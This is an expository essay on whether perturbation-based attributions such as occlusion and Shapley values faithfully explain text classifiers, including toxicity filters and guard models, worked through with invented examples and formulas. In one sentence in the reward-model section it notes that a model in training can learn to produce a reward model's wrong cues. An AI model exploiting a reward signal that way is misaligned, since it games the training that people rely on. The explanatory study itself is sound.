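# Faithfulness of perturbation-based attributions for text classifiers

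## Faithfulness, plausibility and the classifiers to be explained

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks with many millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why the model made a decision. An attribution is one attempt to explain the decision. It is a list of numbers, one for each unit of the input (usually a word), that represent how much each unit contributed to one output of the model.

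Perturbation-based methods explain a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. They change the text, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest kind, removes one word at a time and scores each word by how much the output drops. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a word over every order in which the words could be added. The main alternatives in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, need access to the network's interior. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word, and attention methods use the weights with which the network mixes information between words.

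Anyone who can query a classifier can produce a list like this, but it is much harder to check whether the list gives the real reason for the classifier's prediction.

### From tokens to a score

Before a classifier can process a message, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns the tokens into vectors, passes them through its layers and outputs one number per category, called a logit. Logits can be any real number, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

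Many classifiers are now language models that write their verdict as text. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes one, a filter for prompts in Southeast Asian languages. It computes a logit for each of the 152,064 entries in its vocabulary and picks the likeliest, and the first token it writes is "safe" or "unsafe". That yields a label, but an attribution needs something that can go up and down by degrees. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, a platform for filtering what goes into and comes out of AI systems, obtain a graded score from the same first token. They take the logits *z* of the two candidate words and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

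$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The system flags the text if this probability reaches a threshold that the operator sets, such as 0.5. Wang and Li say that a rival model, Qwen3Guard, allows no such score because it writes its verdict inside a line of structured text. This seems too strong, at least for people who run the model on their own machines, since they can get a score from the logit of the token "Safe" or "Unsafe" in that line.

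The score that an attribution explains can be the probability or the logit. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, allow either, provided that the category stays fixed. If the classifier labelled the original message "unsafe", the score for every altered version is still the score for "unsafe". The choice matters because every word can look unimportant on the probability scale when the classifier is very confident. With two categories, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits. Suppose that deleting a certain word reduces the gap by 2. If the gap goes from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If it goes from 6 to 4, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982. On the probability scale, the word therefore gets 0.46 in the first message and less than 0.02 in the second, although its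 effect on the logit gap is the same.

### A number over each word

A local attribution explains one decision about one message, as opposed to the classifier's habits in general. Here is an invented example. A toxicity classifier gives the message "The gay comedian told awful jokes" a probability of 0.84 of being toxic, and flags it. Occlusion then produces these numbers:

| 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
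|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| The | gay | comedian | told | awful | jokes |

Removing "gay" lowers the score by 0.61, to 0.23, while removing "awful" leaves it at 0.79. The small negative number over "jokes" means that the score rises slightly when that word is removed. People often shorten such a list to a rationale, the one or two words with the highest numbers. Here the rationale would be "gay".

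### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers had often treated the two as the same.

The list above is faithful, at least for single deletions, because the score does depend on "gay". It also looks wrong, because "gay" is not an insult in that sentence, and a moderator who saw the list might well conclude that the explanation tool was broken. A second, hypothetical list for the same decision gives 0.58 to "awful" and 0.04 to "gay". It looks sensible, since "awful" is the only unkind word in the message, but it is false of this classifier. A moderator who saw the second list would conclude that the classifier is a little strict about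 rude words, and would not learn that it penalises mentions of gay people.

The example is made up, but studies have repeatedly found the fault in real classifiers. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives a likely cause. In one dataset that Dixon and colleagues had released for training toxicity classifiers, 868 comments contained the word "gay", and 57.4% of them were toxic. A network that treats the word as evidence of toxicity will make fewer errors on such data. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared two versions of a toxicity model on 77,000 template sentences. The early version gave inflated scores to harmless sentences containing "homosexual", "gay" or "lesbian", and a later version built to reduce the problem still had some of it. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues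 sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services frequently relied on identity terms such as "black". In one set of 400 messages about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Newer results are more mixed. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups and tested four current large language models on the resulting sentences. Differences between groups in false alarms largely disappeared. But two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, so the identity term still affects their classifications.

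Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their distinction that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation of it was correct, they would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot be used to test faithfulness either, because an explanation should work just as well for the model's mistakes. Nor do explanations have to be faithful to improve users' performance, which they illustrate with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

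Jacovi and Goldberg are also sceptical of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation, so it is always possible to find inputs for which it departs from what the model does. They propose instead to assess how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Lists of word scores rest on the further assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg record without endorsing. In the message about the comedian, "awful" might raise the score only when "gay" is near it, and a single number per word cannot show that.

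Reflecting the model's "true reasoning process" is a demanding standard for perturbation-based methods, which never examine the model's internals. Two networks that work differently inside but give every possible text the same score must get the same perturbation-based attributions. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, a definition that fits these methods better. They argue that this definition still leaves much open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original and what counts as agreement. They prove that three existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

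### Toxicity classifiers, guard models and reward models

A toxicity classifier takes in a comment or post and returns one or more scores for categories such as insult, threat or hate. The best known is probably Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. General-purpose language models now do some of the same work. Wang and Song asked their four models for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a written reason. The model writes this confidence as text, and it may not match the probability computed from the logits.

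A guard model is a classifier that labels the prompts to an AI system, or the system's responses, as safe or unsafe. Before the AI system answers, a prompt guard takes the user's request and returns a label or a probability. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a very small prompt guard for Bangla. It refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, sends it to review if the model is too uncertain, and otherwise lets it through.

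A response guard takes in the prompt and the AI system's answer and returns a verdict on the answer. Some models, such as the one in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), classify both prompts and responses. That model also has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Several recent guards work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a model that gives a probability of "unsafe" after every response token, with a rule that stops the answer when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. *PGuard* (2026) also describes token-by-token scores with thresholds, for text and images. These guards produce a series of scores for one answer, so anyone who wants an attribution has to decide which scores to explain.

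A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is, which training uses to push another model towards higher-scoring responses. A guard can also serve this purpose. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as feedback in training and reports that the resulting model was safer and about as helpful as before. A wrong cue makes a guard block a harmless message or let a harmful one pass, but in a reward model it becomes something the model being trained can learn to produce.

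### What people use attributions for

Developers use attributions to find wrong cues. Lenin and colleagues list false alarms that such a search might turn up, in which guards flag "crack" in a text about pastry, "coke" for the drink, or "kill the lights". A high attribution on "kill" would reveal the error. Their own model had a more serious fault: it judged the prompt and largely ignored the response. Almost 98% of the unsafe responses in its first training set were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well in training without using the response. An attribution over the prompt and response together ought to reveal this, with high values on the prompt and low values on the response. The developers instead tested the guard on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. When someone already suspects a particular cue,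 a direct test like this is probably better than attributions, which are more useful when nobody yet knows what to suspect.

This use requires faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation of an error can hide the error's source and lead the developer to correct the wrong thing.

Auditors need faithfulness for much the same reason, since a false list could make a biased service look fair or a fair one look biased. They usually work from outside the company, with no access to gradients or attention weights, so perturbation is the practical option. Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, on the commercial services. They also measured error rates by group and tested the effect of swapping one identity term for another. For Perspective API and Microsoft's service, the SHAP analysis took two weeks of continuous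 requests.

Whether highlights must be faithful is less clear when a moderator reviews a blocked message. If she only wants to find the offensive passage in a long post, highlights that match what people would mark can be enough, because she judges the passage against the rules herself. The highlights have to be faithful if she uses them to decide whether the classifier made a mistake, or if the platform sends them to the user as the reason for the block. Consumer credit law in the United States is similar. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

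Reviewers have difficulty noticing when an explanation fails this standard. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* summarises research in which the fluency of machine-written explanations made human moderators more likely to accept incorrect ones. Those explanations were written reasons, and word scores may be less persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the same danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case for her.

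## How occlusion and Shapley values are defined

Occlusion and Shapley values both use the scores that a classifier gives to incomplete versions of a message. Let $N$ be the set of words in the message, numbered from 1 to $n$. A coalition $S$ is any subset of $N$, and the value function $v(S)$ is the classifier's score when only the words in $S$ are kept. So $v(N)$ is the score of the original message, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the score when every word is missing. These terms come from cooperative game theory, where a coalition is a group of players who earn money together.

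A value function must also specify what replaces a missing word. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based attribution. The formulas are the same whichever value function is used.

### The formulas

The occlusion value of word $i$ is the drop in score when that word goes and everything else stays:

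$$o_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here $N \setminus \{i\}$ means all the words except $i$. Computing the whole list takes $n + 1$ queries to the classifier, or seven for the six-word message about the comedian.

For the Shapley value, imagine starting with no words and restoring them one at a time, each to its original place in the sentence. Each word gets credit for the change in score at the moment it returns. That change depends on which words are already back, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of return:

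$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

$R$ ranges over the $n!$ orders in which the words can be restored, and $P_i^R$ is the set of words restored before word $i$ in order $R$. The word order of the sentence never changes.

Many orders have the same set of words coming before $i$. Grouping them gives an equivalent formula, which Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, use in their review of these methods for language:

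$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

$S$ contains $|S|$ words, which can return in $|S|!$ orders before $i$, and the remaining words can return in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders after it. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In a three-word message, this probability is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the other two words alone, and 1/3 for the two together.

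The largest coalition in the sum is $N \setminus \{i\}$, and its bracket is the occlusion value, with a weight of $1/n$. In a 20-word message, the effect of deleting the word from the real text has a weight of 5%, and the other 95% of the weight is on texts that lack at least one other word. An exact calculation needs the scores of all $2^n$ coalitions, which is 64 for six words and more than a million for twenty, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a sample.

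### Four properties

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings fairly. Its main attraction is that it is provably the only rule with all four of the following properties.

Efficiency means that the words' Shapley values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the scores of the full message and the empty one. When words are added in any single order, each word's change is measured from the score after the previous word, so the changes add up to the whole difference, and so do their averages over all orders. Mosca and colleagues set $v(\varnothing)$ to zero, as game theorists do, but a classifier usually gives an empty text some small score, so one has to subtract it first.

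Symmetry requires that two words get equal attributions if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither changes the score by the same amount. The null player property requires that a word get zero if adding it never changes the score, whichever other words are present. The converse is false, because a word can also get zero when its positive and negative effects cancel out.

Additivity means that a word's attribution for the sum of two scores for the same message is the sum of its attributions for each score. The same holds for differences, which *Shapley in Context* (2026), a paper on classifying financial text, uses to explain why a model prefers one class to another. For a guard model, a word's attribution for the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is its attribution for the "unsafe" logit minus its attribution for the "safe" logit. Attributions for the probability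 can't be calculated from the logit attributions this way, because softmax is nonlinear.

Occlusion also satisfies symmetry, the null player property and additivity, and lacks only efficiency. The axiomatic case for preferring Shapley values therefore depends on whether attributions should add up to the total, and it is not obvious that an explanation needs this.

### Two redundant insults

Suppose a message contains two insults, A and B, and nothing else in it affects the toxicity score. The classifier scores the message 0.05 with neither insult, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.95 with both.

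Deleting A leaves B in place, so the score falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the occlusion value of A is 0.05. The same goes for B. With two words there are only two orders to average for the Shapley values:

| Order of return | Change when A returns | Change when B returns |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| A, then B | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
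| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.90, which is the full rise from 0.05 to 0.95. The occlusion values add up to 0.10.

Someone who read the occlusion values as overall importance would conclude that neither insult matters much, although the message is harmless with both removed. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes an extreme case in which two parts of the input play the same critical role and either one is enough. Occlusion then gives both zero, while their Shapley values are equal and positive. A user who wants to know whether deleting A would get her message past the filter should still look at the occlusion value. Deleting A would not be enough, and the Shapley value of 0.45 is a poor guide here because no single deletion lowers the score by that much.

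### "Kill" and "process"

Suppose a guard model classifies the prompt "How do I kill this process?", and again only two words matter. The probability of "unsafe" is 0.05 with neither word, 0.85 with "kill" alone, 0.05 with "process" alone and 0.10 with both. The guard has learned to associate "kill" with unsafe prompts, except when "process" is also present.

Deleting "kill" lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.05, so its occlusion value is +0.05. Deleting "process" raises the score from 0.10 to 0.85, so its occlusion value is −0.75. The Shapley values are again averages over two orders:

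| Order of return | Change when "kill" returns | Change when "process" returns |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| "kill", then "process" | 0.85 − 0.05 = +0.80 | 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75 |
| "process", then "kill" | 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.425 | −0.375 |

The Shapley values add up to +0.05, the difference between 0.10 and 0.05. The occlusion values add up to −0.70, which does not match any change in the example.

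Occlusion gives "process" a much larger effect than "kill", while the Shapley values put "kill" slightly ahead. Both results follow correctly from the same four scores, but they measure different things. A word's occlusion value is how much the score of this message would fall if that word alone were removed. Its Shapley value is how much the word raises the score on average when it is added to a random selection of the other words, with every size of selection equally likely.

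Which question is better depends on the reader's goal. A developer looking for false alarms would probably learn more from the Shapley value of "kill", because it suggests that the guard would block the word in other settings. For a reviewer who wants to know why this prompt passed, the occlusion value of "process" is more useful. The definition of faithfulness by Shanklin and colleagues does not determine which question is better, because it does not specify which altered inputs count.

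### When the two methods agree

The methods differ because of interactions, which are effects of several words together that are not the sum of their separate effects. For two words $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the two insults this is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.80, so together they add 0.80 less than the sum of their separate effects. For "kill" and "process" it is −0.75.

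Larger groups have interactions too. Let $m(S)$ be whatever the group $S$ contributes beyond the contributions of all its smaller subsets, and for a single word let it be the effect of that word on its own. Then both methods have a simple form:

$$o_i = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The sums run over every group that contains word $i$. Occlusion assigns each word the full value of every interaction it takes part in, while the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the words involved. Each insult has an effect of 0.85 on its own. Occlusion subtracts the full 0.80 for their interaction from each insult, leaving 0.05, and the Shapley value subtracts half of it, leaving 0.45.

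By the formulas above, a word's occlusion and Shapley values are equal only when the word has no interactions or its interactions cancel out. Either would be a coincidence in a real text classifier, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are right in practice that occlusion values, which they call leave-one-out values, are not Shapley values. However, their proof that the two can be equal only in a degenerate case contains an error. They split the Shapley value into $o_i/n$, from the largest coalition, and a remainder from all the smaller ones. They argue that if the word has any effect in a smaller coalition, the remainder is not zero and the two values must differ. But in an additive model, where every word contributes a fixed amount whatever surrounds it, the remainder is exactly $(n-1)/n$ times the occlusion value, so the two values are equal.

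Because a word's effect on the probability shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, probabilities can show an interaction where the logits have none. If the logit gap is −2 for an empty text and each of two words adds 3 to it, the probability is 0.12 with neither word, 0.73 with one and 0.98 with both. The redundancy of the two insults also appears in the logits, so it is not just an effect of the probability scale. Restoring one insult adds 5.1 to the logit gap, and then restoring the other adds only 0.7.

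### Reporting interactions

One remedy is to report interactions alongside the single words. The 1999 index by Grabisch and Roubens averages a pair's interaction over all the coalitions it could join, just as the Shapley value averages a word's contribution. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), Grabisch and Roubens achieved this mainly by giving up efficiency. For the two insults, the index is 0.45 for each word and −0.80 for the pair, so the values sum to 0.10 instead of 0.90.

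The values from later indices again add up to the total. The Shapley–Taylor index has a maximum group size. Smaller groups get only their own effect, while groups of the maximum size also share the contributions of larger groups. With a maximum of two, the insults get 0.85 each and the pair gets −0.80, for a total of 0.90. The *n*-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg keep the Grabisch–Roubens values for the largest groups and adjust those for smaller groups so that all the values add up to the total. They match the Shapley–Taylor values for two words but can differ for longer texts.

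These indices give the reader many values to examine, since a 20-word message has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A negative interaction is also ambiguous. As *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out, it may mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. The insults substitute for each other and "process" switches off the other word in its pair, yet the interactions are similar, at −0.80 and −0.75. Telling these cases apart also requires the single-word effects, which are 0.85 and 0.85 for the insults and 0.80 and 0.00 for the pair with "process".

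### Transformers and additive functions

Mosca and colleagues write that words interact strongly and that their contribution depends heavily on context. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, go further and argue that interactions are built into the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models.

Leemann and colleagues start from the attention mechanism, in which a transformer computes a vector for each token and takes a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that add up to one. If the input is one token repeated several times, all the vectors are identical, so their average is the same however many there are. The output for "perfect" is therefore the same as for "perfect perfect perfect", whereas in an additive model the score would rise by a fixed amount with each repetition. They conclude that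 no such network can represent an additive function, except trivial ones whose output is constant or depends only on the first token. They extend the proof to any number of layers.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that real transformers add to each token's vector to mark its place in the sequence. With these, a transformer could in principle count repetitions, but the paper argues that one of reasonable size could not learn to do so for all possible inputs. It tests this on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, small models from 2018 and 2019. The models were trained on artificial texts made from ten words, each with a fixed weight, so that the correct log odds were exactly additive. When tested on repetitions of "perfect", the transformers gave almost constant outputs, while a simple fully connected network came close to the correct log odds. The Shapley values estimated for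 BERT and GPT-2 were above the word's true weight of 1.5 in short sequences and below it in long ones.

However, the models had to extrapolate to the test inputs, because a random fifteen-word text from that vocabulary would almost never be "perfect" repeated fifteen times. The estimates were also too high or too low relative to the weights that generated the data, but they may have accurately described what BERT had learned.

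The result also does not make Shapley values invalid for transformers, since the formula works for any value function, additive or not. The problem comes when people read the numbers as predictions, so that a word with a value of 0.45 should lower the score by 0.45 when it goes. That reading assumes an additive model. Leemann and colleagues measured how badly such predictions do by removing up to ten tokens at random from real reviews. Their own alternative gives each token two numbers, a value $u_i$ and an importance $s_i$, and predicts the log odds as a weighted average:

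$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The new method's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best method that gives each token a single score. But on a standard test that uses only the ranking of the tokens, Shapley estimates did as well as the new method. So single scores may still rank the tokens usefully, even if their sizes are poor predictions.

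### Fair division and explanation

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes a more basic objection, that a fair way to divide earnings need not be a good way to explain a prediction. The additivity axiom concerns the sum of two games, which has no obvious meaning, although players may care about fairness across both. The paper quotes game theorists who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without it, those other axioms would allow giving zero to the null players and an equal share to everyone else, which would explain nothing.

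Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values make sense for an additive model with independent features. If the model is $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, feature $i$ changes the score by $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ in every coalition, where $E[X_i]$ is the feature's average, so averaging over coalitions gives the same amount. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and each has an average of zero, every incomplete coalition has a value of zero, so all $d$ features get the same share of the output, even if one of them is far larger than the rest. This seems a less serious problem for text, where a word is either present or absent. If a phrase is offensive only when all three of its words are there, equal shares look reasonable.

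Kumar and colleagues' argument about how people explain things carries over better. People tend to explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen, and they are selective about which contrast they use. In an example the paper borrows, a beetle has two mutations, either of which makes its wings grow long at certain temperatures. People prefer to cite the temperature as the cause because it was necessary and neither mutation was. A moderation classifier could have the same structure if it flags a message only when "you" appears with at least one of two insults. Suppose a message contains all three words, and the score is 1 for flagged messages and 0 for others. The Shapley values are then 2/3 for "you" and 1/6 for each insult. The occlusion values are 1, 0 and 0, which fits the preference for necessary causes but gives the insults no credit. I doubt either list would satisfy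 a moderator.

Two papers make a related objection to the coalitions themselves. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one gets zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because some sets of features should not count in an explanation, although every coalition is acceptable in a game. The prompt about the process is a mild case, since half of the weight behind the +0.425 for "kill" comes from a text without "process", which the user did not write.

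### What a complete attribution can leave open

In the two-insult example, the score is 0.05 with neither insult and 0.95 with both. Suppose the score with exactly one insult is some unknown number $s$. Symmetry and efficiency alone fix the Shapley values at 0.45 each, whatever $s$ is, so they can't distinguish classifiers that differ only in $s$. But deleting one insult lowers the score by $0.95 - s$, which does depend on $s$. If $s$ is 0.05, the deletion lowers the score as much as removing both insults would. If $s$ is 0.90, it lowers the score by only 0.05, and if $s$ is 0.97, it raises the score by 0.02.

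*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, another name for efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. Linearity here means that the method treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient method, meet both conditions. Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

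The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little way from its present value. She has two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises and that it stays flat, and she must choose between them by looking only at the attribution. Her specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis among all the models for which it is true. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing the second among all the models for which that one is true. Under the theorem's conditions,

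$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so she cannot be sure of doing better than guessing.

The proof requires that the baseline inputs include some values of the feature outside the small range in question. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second condition. The model's behaviour near the input can then be held fixed while the function is changed further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and have the same attribution.

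Complete and linear attribution methods exist, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from them. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. In almost all the experiments, Shapley estimates and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at telling whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output and at telling whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. The experiments did not include text. The proof is for continuous features, and Bilodeau and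 colleagues say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem does not directly apply to deletions, although the example with $s$ shows that the same ambiguity arises there.

Bilodeau and colleagues themselves suggest stating the question precisely and querying the model directly. For models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, they prove that enough random queries will detect sensitivity to a feature with a probability as close to one as the user wants. But in their example, detecting whether ten pixels matter more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

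Many questions about text take much less computation to answer. To find out whether deleting "gay" would get a message past the filter, one can delete it and run the classifier again. The resulting change in score is the occlusion value, so the objection does not apply to occlusion when the question is about a single deletion. Two suspect words require four queries: one with both words present, one with each word deleted separately, and one with both deleted. These four scores determine the occlusion and Shapley values for the two words, as well as their interaction.

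Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley values but allow that they might help guide an investigation, so the values may still be useful for deciding what to query.

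## Removing a word from text, compared with tables and images

A classifier can only score a text, so anyone computing an attribution has to choose a text to represent the message with some words removed. Two people can apply the same formula to the same classifier and message and get different attributions if one deletes the words and the other replaces them.

### Ways to remove one word

In this invented example, a classifier that scores messages for threats gives "I would never hurt you" a score of 0.04. To remove "never", one can delete it, replace it with a special token (□ in the table), or try other words that a language model suggests.

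| Method | What the classifier receives | Grammar | Position of "hurt" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | I would hurt you | Correct | Moves forward by one | Reversed |
| Mask token | I would □ hurt you | Has a gap | Same | Unclear |
| Padding token | I would □ hurt you | Has a gap | Same | Unclear, or reversed if the network skips the gap |
| Unknown-word token | I would □ hurt you | Has a gap | Same | Unclear |
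| Sampled words | I would never / not / gladly hurt you | Usually correct | Usually the same | Varies with the word |

Deleting "never" from "I would never hurt you" leaves a fluent threat, "I would hurt you". If the threat scores 0.91 and the original message scores 0.04, the occlusion value of "never" is 0.04 − 0.91 = −0.87. This value is useful because it shows that "never" keeps the message's score low, although the deletion arguably adds a threat instead of just removing information. Deleting "hurt" is more of a problem. It leaves "I would never you", which nobody writes, and the score for that string may be poor evidence of how the classifier uses "hurt".

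Deleting a word also shifts every later word by one place. Transformers encode positions, so the shift could change a classifier's score even if the deleted word itself had no effect.

Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in their positions. BERT, a 2018 language model on which many classifiers build, was first trained to guess words hidden behind this token. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, reject the mask token because it never appears when BERT is later trained as a classifier. The objection is fair, although the token did appear in BERT's earlier training. Models that generate text usually have no mask token, so experimenters substitute a made-up string. In moderation, a blank may also look like a censored swear word or an attempt to get around the filter.

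Padding tokens normally extend short texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length, and the software makes the network ignore them. When a padding token replaces a word in the middle of a sentence, the experimenter can either let the network process it or hide it from the other tokens, though a hosted service may not allow hiding it. The unknown-word token stands for words outside the vocabulary, and classifiers that split rare words into fragments seldom encounter it in ordinary text.

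In an example from Kim and colleagues, a sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, which reduced the odds by a factor of almost six. When they replaced the comma with "a", the probability was 0.977. The larger drop therefore seems to come from the padding token rather than the loss of the comma.

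### Replacements from a language model

Kim and colleagues propose a method called input marginalization, which averages the classifier's score over the words that could plausibly fill the gap. BERT supplies the probability of each word:

$$v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the message with a gap at word $i$, $w$ ranges over the vocabulary, and $f(x_{-i}, w)$ is the classifier's score with $w$ in the gap. Kim and colleagues then compare log odds, but probabilities are enough to see how the method works.

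Suppose the language model fills the gap in "I would □ hurt you" with "never" 85% of the time, "not" 10% and "gladly" 5%, and the classifier scores the resulting messages 0.04, 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted average is 0.09, so "never" gets an attribution of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, compared with −0.87 under deletion. The attribution is smaller for the same classifier because the language model usually puts "never" back, so the method hardly removes it.

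Pham, Bui and colleagues show in *Double Trouble* (2021) that this happens systematically. In a review that contained the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" and "stone" probabilities of about 98% each. Both words got attributions near zero, which stayed near zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights three times. On the three datasets they used, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49%, 60% and 65% of the time. A better language model would make the problem worse, because it would guess more words correctly.

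An attribution is supposed to describe the classifier, which might depend heavily on "stepping" even if the other words make it almost certain. One can still defend the near-zero values, because a word that predictable adds almost no information to the message.

The attributions also depend on which language model fills the gaps. Kim and colleagues explained one classifier's decisions first with ordinary BERT and then with a version trained further on movie reviews. The attribution for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard this as an improvement, because neither word should matter much to a review's sentiment. However, the classifier had not changed, so at least one of the two sets of attributions must misrepresent how much the classifier relies on these words.

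Input marginalization also takes a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and even after dropping the very unlikely ones, Kim and colleagues had to try an average of 791 words per gap. For a 20-word message, that means about 16,000 queries, compared with 21 for deletion. Pham and colleagues used only the ten most likely words, which takes about 200 queries, and reached the same conclusions.

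The main evidence that the replacements improve attributions came from an erasure test that also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues found that such a test favours attributions computed in the same way. On four other kinds of test, they found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion. Replacements did seem to help LIME, a popular method that scores each word using many random versions of the text with about half the words missing. The gain was small but consistent on tests that retrain the classifier, though the replacements did not make LIME's attributions agree better with human highlights.

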